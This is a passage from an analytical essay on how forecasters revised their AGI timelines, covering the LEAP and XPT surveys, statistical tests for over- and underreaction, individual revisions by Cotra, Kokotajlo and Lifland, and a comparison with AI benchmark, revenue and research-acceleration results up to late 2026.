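In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to run for three years. At launch it had about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, plus 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or done very well on Good Judgment Open.

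The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, based on forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave about an 80% chance.

The condition makes these dates earlier than ordinary medians. The experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if the condition held, and they thought the condition was 80% likely to hold. If we treat their medians as one person's beliefs, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Their quartiles imply an unconditional median of around 2058.

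The question was also about recognition, because forecasters had to predict when more than half the panelists would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, an AI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. An AI that did this for accountants and programmers but not for judges would not qualify, nor would one that a company kept for its own use. The panel might take years to agree even after a qualifying system went on sale.

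In the XPT, superforecasters put advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. In LEAP, they put AGI in 2047, three years earlier than the experts. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years sooner than the experts. The people and the questions were different in the two studies, so the 13-year difference between the superforecasters' dates is not a revision. The experts' date was later in LEAP than in the XPT, probably in part because LEAP recruited far more economists and policy researchers.

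In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

These are small changes for nine months of rapid progress. About three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more and 11% lowered it by more. New participants can't explain the rise, though they might on Metaculus, because the same people answered the same question each time. The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far as the experts, so the groups converged. These changes don't measure how either group reacted to ChatGPT, since the first answers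 came more than two years after its release.

### The case for moving slowly

The history of AI forecasting is a reason not to change a timeline much after one impressive year. The XPT teams noted that people had been predicting human-level machines for about 75 years and had usually been too optimistic. The demanding definitions of AGI were another reason for caution, because ChatGPT was evidence about only some of the skills they required.

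A change can also look small because the forecast started low. Samotsvety's revision for 2042 required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2. Evidence that strong would raise the XPT superforecasters' 1% for 2030 to only 2%, and their 20.5% for 2050 to 34%. But people who thought rapid progress unlikely should learn more from seeing it, and superforecasters had underestimated near-term AI progress by more than the experts had, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

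Distrust of persuasive arguments is harder to assess. It is easy to produce a clever argument for an early date, and forecasters who have seen many confident predictions fail are right to discount it. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side in the XPT changed the other's views on the risks much, despite payments for persuasion. The researchers thought this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes's rule requires, but less puzzling if people, experts as much as superforecasters, looked for confirmation of their existing beliefs when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

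The format may partly explain the failure to persuade. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by the time they came. Another thought written comment threads were unsuited to such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the arguments for early AGI were bad.

A stronger objection from critics, which also applies to Samotsvety, is that the superforecasters' skill may not carry over to AGI timelines. Many of them forecast spending on training by starting from the present level and adding a modest change. That method often works on political and economic questions that resolve within two years, but it works badly for a quantity that doubles every year or so. 80,000 Hours gives their AGI dates less weight because of this error and their lack of expertise in AI. Carlsmith also deferred to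 them only partly, because their record on long-range questions was less proven and their written arguments had not persuaded him much.

AI experts have no proven record on forecasts for 2050 either. By 2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers, and participants' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-run risks.

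## Did forecasters react too much or too little?

Forecasters overreact when they change a forecast by more than the evidence warrants, and underreact when they change it by less. Whether a forecast turns out to be right doesn't prove that the forecaster reacted correctly to the evidence, since luck also affects the outcome. Critics accused AGI forecasters of both errors in 2022 and 2023, long before anyone could compare the new dates with later progress.

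### The charge of overreaction

The economist Robin Hanson thought ChatGPT had set off another false alarm about automation. Shortly before GPT-4's release, he wrote in *AI Risk Again* (Hanson, 2023) that bursts of anxiety about automation had come roughly every three decades since the 1930s. Each time, he wrote, impressive demonstrations led many people to fear, wrongly, that machines would soon take over all human work. He expected AI to transform the economy sometime in the next few centuries.

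Even on Hanson's count of three failed bursts, Laplace's rule of succession gives the fourth a one-in-five chance of success, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it. Hanson's long timeline also had problems. He had once arrived at about 300 years by asking AI researchers how far their fields had come toward human ability. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, checked some of their answers. One of the researchers, Melanie Mitchell, had estimated 5% progress on analogical reasoning in 20 years, a pace that would leave 380 years to go. Mitchell had used puzzles in which the solver applies a change in one string of letters to another string. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of this kind, and it got nine right.

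Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, recalled Hanson's prediction that AI would be able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. But language models learned from ordinary writing first, so anyone who had shared Hanson's expectations had good reason to shorten their timeline, regardless of what people had feared in the 1930s.

In a comment on Leong's post about the falling Metaculus dates, titotal predicted an AI bubble like the dot-com boom and no AGI for at least ten years. Titotal expected deep learning to disappoint wherever training data were scarce or mistakes did serious damage, as with self-driving cars. In November 2025 another reader of the post, Yarrow Bouchard, thought these predictions still looked good. But the lack of AGI by then is only weak evidence for titotal's forecast. Someone with a median AGI date ten years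 away and a constant yearly chance of AGI would have given that outcome an 83% chance, so the likelihood ratio in titotal's favor is only 1.2.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", offer a different argument for restraint. They expect its effects to be as large as those of the industrial revolution, but they expect society to adapt step by step, as it did to electricity. In a keynote to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) complained that the public sees rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI agents will soon take everyone's job.

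This is a good reason to revise a forecast of economic transformation by less than a forecast of technical ability. It doesn't show that the revisions in the researcher surveys or on Metaculus were too large, because those questions are about what AI can do. Narayanan also allows that AI able to improve itself could break the pattern, but he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Cotra's most important reason for her shorter forecast was that AI might automate AI research, so she and Narayanan disagree mainly about how much that would change.

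In *AI Timelines* (2023), the dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil gave the compute models a lot of weight but thought they probably left out important things and lacked the evidence to justify such extraordinary predictions. Thin evidence is a reason for a wider forecast, though, which includes more early dates as well as more late ones. To get a late median, Erdil also needed a prior that favored slow change.

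### Forecasters who defended their revisions

David Johnston, a Metaculus user, moved his forecast for weak AGI from 2034 to 2026 when DeepMind announced Gato, which could both chat and play Atari games. Kokotajlo objected that Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years, so Metaculus users should have updated sooner. Johnston replied that he had mainly doubted whether anyone would try to build one system for both language and games. If nobody found that exciting, he said, AI might have all the required abilities long before anyone met the question's conditions.

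Both can be right, because Gato contained little that was technically new but showed that a leading lab was interested in exactly the combination the question required. The same eight-year revision would have been much harder to justify in a forecast for AGI in general.

Matthew Barnett's revision after ChatGPT is harder to judge, because Barnett was correcting earlier ignorance, not responding to new capabilities. Barnett had believed that language models would struggle to reason through many steps, where one mistake can ruin the whole answer. But according to *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett had already built a model that forecast human-level language models by 2030, and had not trusted it.

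Whether such a correction is an overreaction depends on the new forecast, not on how much news arrived that month. If Barnett's old forecast left out evidence from 2020 and 2021, the underreaction happened then, and the new forecast should include that evidence. The revision should therefore be larger than ChatGPT alone would justify, because a smaller one would leave the earlier mistake uncorrected.

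A striking product can bias forecasts by making people recheck only the assumptions that had pointed to a late date. Barnett listed five reasons for the revision and also cut the expected delay from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. All six changes shortened the forecast, whereas Cotra's list included two considerations that favored a later date. One of Barnett's reasons was that almost everyone else was shortening their timelines. Barnett discounted this for the bandwagon effect, but if many of those people had also been reacting to ChatGPT, Barnett still counted some of the same evidence twice. Even so, there is little sign that Barnett shortened the forecast too much, because the new median of 2047 was ten years later than the date from another model Barnett had just built.

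### The charge of reacting too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades, mocked Metaculus users on 18 April 2022, after their forecast date for weak AGI had moved about five years closer. He described them as people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and suggested they might do better to forecast what their own forecast would be in three years. When the date moved closer again after Gato, he wrote that he had not changed his mind, because people could have reached the same conclusion without waiting for Gato.

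The serious argument behind the mockery is that researchers had published scaling laws by 2020, and anyone who believed them should have expected models to keep improving fast. Greg Colbourn, commenting on Leong's post, thought the fire alarm for AGI had first rung inside DeepMind in 2017 or OpenAI in 2020. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* had heard that MIRI's timelines barely changed in five years because AI had progressed about as quickly as people there expected. Algorithmic progress also turned out to be much faster than Cotra had assumed, so forecasts based on her rate were too late.

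Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had no record of forecasts that anyone could score. Yudkowsky replied that his suggestion in April had implied that the date for general AI would move earlier again within three years, and it had done so in a month. Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A commenter called artifex thought the prediction was too easy to earn credit, and gave an 80% chance that the date would move five years earlier sometime in the next three years.

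Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made a more modest defense. Yudkowsky had said publicly that his median was well before 2050, and a Metaculus forecast later moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger thought this was real evidence in Yudkowsky's favor but justified only a small update, because Yudkowsky had never given a full set of probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on one bet, about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favors Yudkowsky, but only by a likelihood ratio of 2.

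When other forecasters move toward your view, it is also weaker evidence of your accuracy than it seems. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, imagines ten events that well-informed people correctly think are each 90% likely. You say 99% for all of them. If nine happen, the crowd will have moved toward you on those nine, and you will seem to have been ahead of it. Yet your average squared error is 0.098, compared with 0.090 for the crowd's original forecasts, because you were more confident about the event that didn't happen.

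### Being alarmed in advance

Carlsmith's 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, advises forecasters on how to avoid reacting too slowly. If they expect a future system to alarm them, they should already be partly alarmed, in proportion to how likely they think the system is.

In one of his examples, you think it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should be

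$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 42\%$$

People often give a much lower number because GPT-6 still feels distant. Suppose you wrongly imagine that even a scary GPT-6 would raise your estimate only to 20%. You would then happily agree to sell, once it arrives, a $30 ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. When GPT-6 comes out and your estimate jumps to 50%, you have to sell for $30 something you now think is worth $50. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting the money.)

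Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these estimates meant about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if such AI were built. When he imagined actually facing it, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he concluded that 5% was too low.

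A forecaster who in 2021 thought something like ChatGPT was likely by 2023, and knew that using it would make AGI by 2040 seem probable, should have raised their estimate of AGI by 2040 in 2021. Some forecasters should even have moved their AGI dates later. Cotra thought that products in 2023 had reached the level she had naively pictured for 2021, so ChatGPT's arrival gave her no reason to expect AGI sooner.

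Carlsmith's argument shows that two estimates conflict, but not which one is wrong. He compares the problem to that of a nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board. The flyer shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because the later fear is the mistake. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more of what happened by then. This is a good reason to trust a reaction formed over months of using a model, but a weaker one when the reaction comes from a first evening with a chatbot.

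### Looking for the effect of salience

People may give evidence more weight than it deserves when it catches their attention. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model one way this can happen. In their model, people who give too little weight to their previous beliefs overreact to new information, and their views keep shifting with the latest signals instead of settling.

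The same person can also overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AGI forecasters do the same, they could have underreacted to years of steady scaling and then overreacted to a single launch, in which case Hanson and Yudkowsky would both be partly right.

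ChatGPT's release is a good test of whether attention alone moved forecasts, because it attracted enormous attention but added little to what specialists knew about the technology. The weak-AGI date on Metaculus hardly moved in the nine days after the release, which is evidence against a large immediate effect on people who already followed AI closely enough to forecast it. There could still have been a slower effect over the winter, as public excitement grew.

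Another sign of overreaction is a revision that later reverses. On the harder Metaculus question, the date fell from mid-2057 in early April 2022 to June 2036 at one point in July. By September it had moved back to July 2043, according to figures that artifex recorded. About a third of the fall had reversed, and no obvious setback for AI explains why. The crowd probably overshot that summer, months before ChatGPT. But by March 2023 the date was earlier than it had been in July 2022.

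Some reversal is normal on Metaculus. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that when the community's probability rose one day, it tended to fall the next. The effect was strongest on questions with few forecasts, which suggests it came from random noise. On the most popular questions, the probability tended slightly to keep moving in the same direction, but the author was not fully convinced that this was real.

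Individual forecasters changed direction too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks well-known people who have published several dates for AGI. Most of them moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, nearly all those who revised their dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised moved earlier again. Forecasters who overreact to recent news would produce this pattern, but so would sensible forecasters if the news was good, then disappointing, then good again. Some did have specific reasons for their 2025 revisions, such as Lifland's corrections to a model. The reversals are a reason to suspect that the 2023 and 2024 revisions went too far, but they don't prove it.

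### Measuring movement against uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin devised a test for excessive movement that does not require anyone to know what the right forecast was. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the probability $p$ is 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in $p$. For a rational forecaster, these must balance on average:

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[\,p_{\text{start}}(1-p_{\text{start}}) - p_{\text{end}}(1-p_{\text{end}})\,\right]$$

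Rational people who change their minds a lot should, on average, become more certain. Someone who keeps making large changes and stays just as unsure is probably reacting to noise.

Cotra raised her forecast for 2036 from 15% to 35%. The movement is the square of that change, $0.20^2 = 0.04$. Her uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, rose from 0.1275 to 0.2275, which counts as a reduction of $-0.10$. The movement therefore exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.14.

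This looks bad only because we haven't counted the other possible outcomes. A rational forecaster who puts the probability at 15% might be waiting for news that has a 20% chance of raising it to 35% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 10%.

| News | Chance | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 35% | 20% | 0.0400 | −0.1000 | **+0.1400** |
| Down to 10% | 80% | 0.0025 | 0.0375 | **−0.0350** |
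| Weighted average | | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | **0** |

The forecaster does nothing wrong in either case. If the surprising news arrives, the excess is 0.14, exactly as in Cotra's revision.

A whole series of increases can be rational too. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election if they avoid a gaffe in each of the last three weeks, and lose otherwise. If the chance of a gaffe is 50% each week, a rational observer initially puts the chance of winning at 12.5%, then raises it to 25%, 50% and finally 100% as each week passes without a gaffe. This path, which would occur one time in eight, has three times as much movement as reduction in uncertainty, even though the observer was right at every step.

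Here is the same calculation for four of the published revisions:

| Revision | Old → new | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, TAI by 2036 | 15% → 35% | 0.040 | −0.100 | +0.140 |
| Samotsvety, AGI by 2042 | 32% → 50% | 0.032 | −0.032 | +0.065 |
| AI Impacts surveys, HLMI by 2047 | 33% → 50% | 0.029 | −0.029 | +0.058 |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, advanced planning AI by 2070 | 67.5% → 80% | 0.016 | 0.059 | −0.044 |

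All four groups moved toward earlier dates, so the sign of each excess depends only on where the group started. The first three started below 50% and moved toward it, which makes their excesses positive. The superforecasters started above 50% and moved away from it, which makes theirs negative. The Samotsvety and survey figures also include changes in the question or in who answered, which the test would count as changes of mind.

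Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when total movement is at least 3, but these four revisions add up to about 0.12. A fair test would need probabilities for fixed dates from many forecasters, including people who became more skeptical. People who haven't changed their minds seldom publish an update, so a collection of famous revisions will contain too much movement even if forecasters in general are rational.

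With enough data, the test can detect overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, which is a moderate overreaction. The test is less suited to detecting a steady drift in one direction, which is what critics of slow updating complain about.

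### Do revisions stop too soon?

Economists have another test for underreaction. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare each revision of a forecast with the error that remains after it:

$$x - F_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta\,(F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}}) + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the outcome, $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are successive forecasts of it, and $\alpha$ is the average error when a forecast doesn't change. If $\beta$ is positive, outcomes tend to lie beyond the new forecast, in the direction of the revision, so the forecasters should have revised more. If $\beta$ is negative, they revised too much.

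Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs of underreaction among professional forecasters in the United States and other countries. A group can underreact even when all its members are rational, because some of them may not have heard the latest news. Suppose a group expects 2% inflation, news arrives that justifies 4%, and only half of them hear it. The group's average forecast rises to 3%, which is still a point too low, although nobody misjudged what they knew. But slow news can't be the whole explanation, because Fuhrer, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that individual professional forecasters also underreact to new information.

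Nobody can run this test on AGI dates until AGI arrives, so the closest substitute is to run it on short-range forecasts of AI progress that have already resolved. In July 2022 Hypermind's forecasters raised their forecast for the next year's MATH score, but not by enough, and their new MMLU forecast was also too low. Steinhardt's forecasts missed in both directions. The results suggest that ordinary forecasters underreacted in 2022, but two benchmarks and one year are not enough to estimate $\beta$.

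For AGI itself, we can check whether the direction of one revision predicts the direction of the next. Lifland's published medians from 2021 to January 2026 contain seven revisions. In five of the six successive pairs, both revisions went the same way. If the directions were coin flips, at least five pairs would match about 11% of the time. This is weak evidence that Lifland revised his forecasts in steps that were too small, and his definition of what he was forecasting also changed over the period.

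Lewis points out that forecasters can revise repeatedly in the same direction without making a mistake. But as time passes without AGI, the probability that it arrives by a fixed date should tend to fall, so forecasters should raise it repeatedly only if they see evidence for AGI or are correcting an earlier mistake. Repeated increases are therefore a somewhat better sign of underreaction than a steady decline would be.

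### The forecasts are not independent

The repeated shortening of timelines would be much more convincing if forecasters had reached their conclusions separately. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, including surveys, prediction platforms and compute models. But the people using those methods read the same papers, tried the same chatbots and paid attention to each other's forecasts.

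Cotra shortened her forecast partly because of Davidson's work, and Davidson had built his model on hers. Lifland thinks Cotra's update probably influenced his own. Barnett counted other people's shorter timelines as evidence, and Johnston admitted deferring somewhat to the Metaculus community. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys are less likely to have followed these debates, so their 13-year shift is the most useful separate check among the group revisions, although they too had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4.

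When several forecasters shorten their timelines, it matters whether they relied on the same evidence. By the reasoning behind Carlsmith's rule about doubling, someone who rationally gives AGI a 15% chance by some date should think it at most 43% likely ($15/35$) that they will ever raise this to 35%. If five such forecasters relied on entirely separate evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be at most 1.4%, so if they all did, we would have good reason to think their original forecasts had been too late. If they all relied on the same evidence, the chance could be as high as 43%, and we would learn hardly more from five revisions than from one.

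## How the revised forecasts compare with AI progress up to late 2026

Most of the revised forecasts put AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, so nobody can grade them yet. Suppose that in March 2023 one forecaster gave a 50% chance of AGI within 17 years and another gave a 50% chance within 37, each assuming a constant yearly chance. The first would have given an 86% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026, and the second 93%. The absence of AGI so far favors the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

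We can already check forecasts of test scores, revenue and other near-term results. Forecasters who repeatedly expect too little progress over a year or two have probably put AGI too late as well, if the same kind of progress leads to AGI. A single miss is weak evidence of bias, because an event with a 10% chance should sometimes happen, but several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence.

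### Test scores, revenue and the economy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 XPT questions with known answers by mid-2025. On four AI tests, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
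| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | **2.3%** | 8.6% |

Each result was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios would exaggerate the experts' advantage, because largely the same advances produced all four results. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but they did worse there. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that individuals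 in both did worse than an algorithm that simply extended the current trend.

Those forecasts all predate ChatGPT. To see whether forecasters revised enough afterwards, we need predictions from 2025 and 2026. Todd collected several in October 2026, including some he made himself for the LEAP panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, **94%** by September 2026 |
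| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

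Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks, but AI still passed his end-of-2026 figures a year early. He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled its score to 20% may be close to reaching 40%, rather than 22%.

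In spring 2026, forecasts of METR's time horizon still matched its older, slower trend. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, the record would grow to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. But the doubling time in 2025 had been closer to 135 days, which would give 5.6 hours, close to the six hours Todd had forecast. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

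The comparison is biased toward finding forecasts too slow. By October 2026, a forecast for December could already be shown to be too low, if AI had passed it, but not too high. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Metaculus users in 2023 expected weak AGI by 2025, which was too early. Todd also found company leaders slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

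Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by now, and there has been none. People with early and late AGI dates mostly agreed on this, so it is no reason to lengthen a forecast of what AI can do. It matters more for Cotra's TAI, which requires economic growth to become ten times faster. Rapid AI progress with little visible effect on growth is consistent with a long delay between AI progress and faster growth, but the years before a sudden economic change would look the same.

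### Thirty years early in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. A median of 2054 with a constant yearly chance implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Todd himself had forecast a 7% chance of one by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and problems that need a new idea.

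The early mathematics result doesn't justify moving the researchers' date for HLMI, when machines can do every task, earlier by the same 28 years. The 2023 respondents had put HLMI three years before that result, which now seems to have come first, while AI still can't do many ordinary physical jobs. Researchers were probably wrong about the order in which AI would acquire abilities as well as the speed, so early success in mathematics is a poor guide to when the slowest abilities will arrive.

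Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to current methods, because a computer can often check an answer or a proof. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described a similar pattern in programming in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He estimated that AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, when he had expected it to be four times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thought the time horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's. The typical research job contains both kinds of work, so strong results on easily checked tasks overstate how much of the job AI can do.

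### A series of forecasts that moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project have revised their dates more often, and explained them more fully, than almost anyone else. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's median years for AGI, the first two of which it inferred from his answers to a related question:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
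| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| **December 2022 to January 2025** | **2027** |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

Kokotajlo had made his big revision in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out. He moved his date only two years between 2021 and the weeks after ChatGPT's release, and he did not change it in response to GPT-4. Lifland, who started later, moved his date 12 years over the period that included GPT-4.

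Kokotajlo and Lifland both lengthened their forecasts in 2025. Kokotajlo attributed his change mostly to an argument, which Lifland helped develop, about the gap that would remain between high benchmark scores and real automation. He suspected that he found it convincing because larger training runs were bringing smaller improvements.

Greenblatt also lengthened his timeline, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought a sudden jump in 2025 fairly likely, and it didn't happen. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. This implies a likelihood ratio of 0.53, about as strong as the evidence behind Samotsvety's revision after ChatGPT but in the opposite direction. A reader asked whether he was overreacting to one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather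 than as capable as possible. Greenblatt had looked at several months of data, but the question was fair, and progress in 2026 was faster than he had expected.

Forecasts shortened again in 2026. The AI Futures Project now focused on the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the start of the year and April. By August his median was November 2027, while his colleague Brendan Halstead expected the Automated Coder in January 2029 and Lifland expected it in January 2030.

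Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained the simplest version of their new method. Let $u$ be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that $u-1$, the extra output, doubles every $T$ months. Kokotajlo estimated that $u$ was 2, that $T$ was 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a $u$ of 20:

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

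This gives May 2028. The group's full model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research and gives earlier dates, but its inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive in April 2026, while a METR study had measured a speed-up for programmers of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered an underestimate.

All three forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. The group also compared events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, and judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland kept his date later than the model's, partly because the group's previous model had been too optimistic and the new one might contain undiscovered mistakes.

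The group changed its forecasts much more sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers, if the AI worked alone and the researchers worked without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it an even chance by the end of 2028, so the time remaining until his median had at least halved. The main reason for the group's change was a new estimate from METR.

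### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They wanted to know whether AI was accelerating the company's research. For the part they could publish, they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models that the company had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

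| Comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 | Rate of progress since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | **1.9 times** (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and a smaller share in late 2025. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues used. In their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under Kokotajlo's assumptions and lower still under the other forecasters' assumptions.

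Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that for AI progress to double, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. If growth in training compute doesn't speed up, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Improving them takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final guess was about ten times. Anthropic employees' own estimate was similar, at about 12 times, but it is limited support because people often misjudge how much AI helps them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

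Outsiders can't check the central claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, including their reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considered the finding significant but noted that it rests largely on tasks with clear answers.

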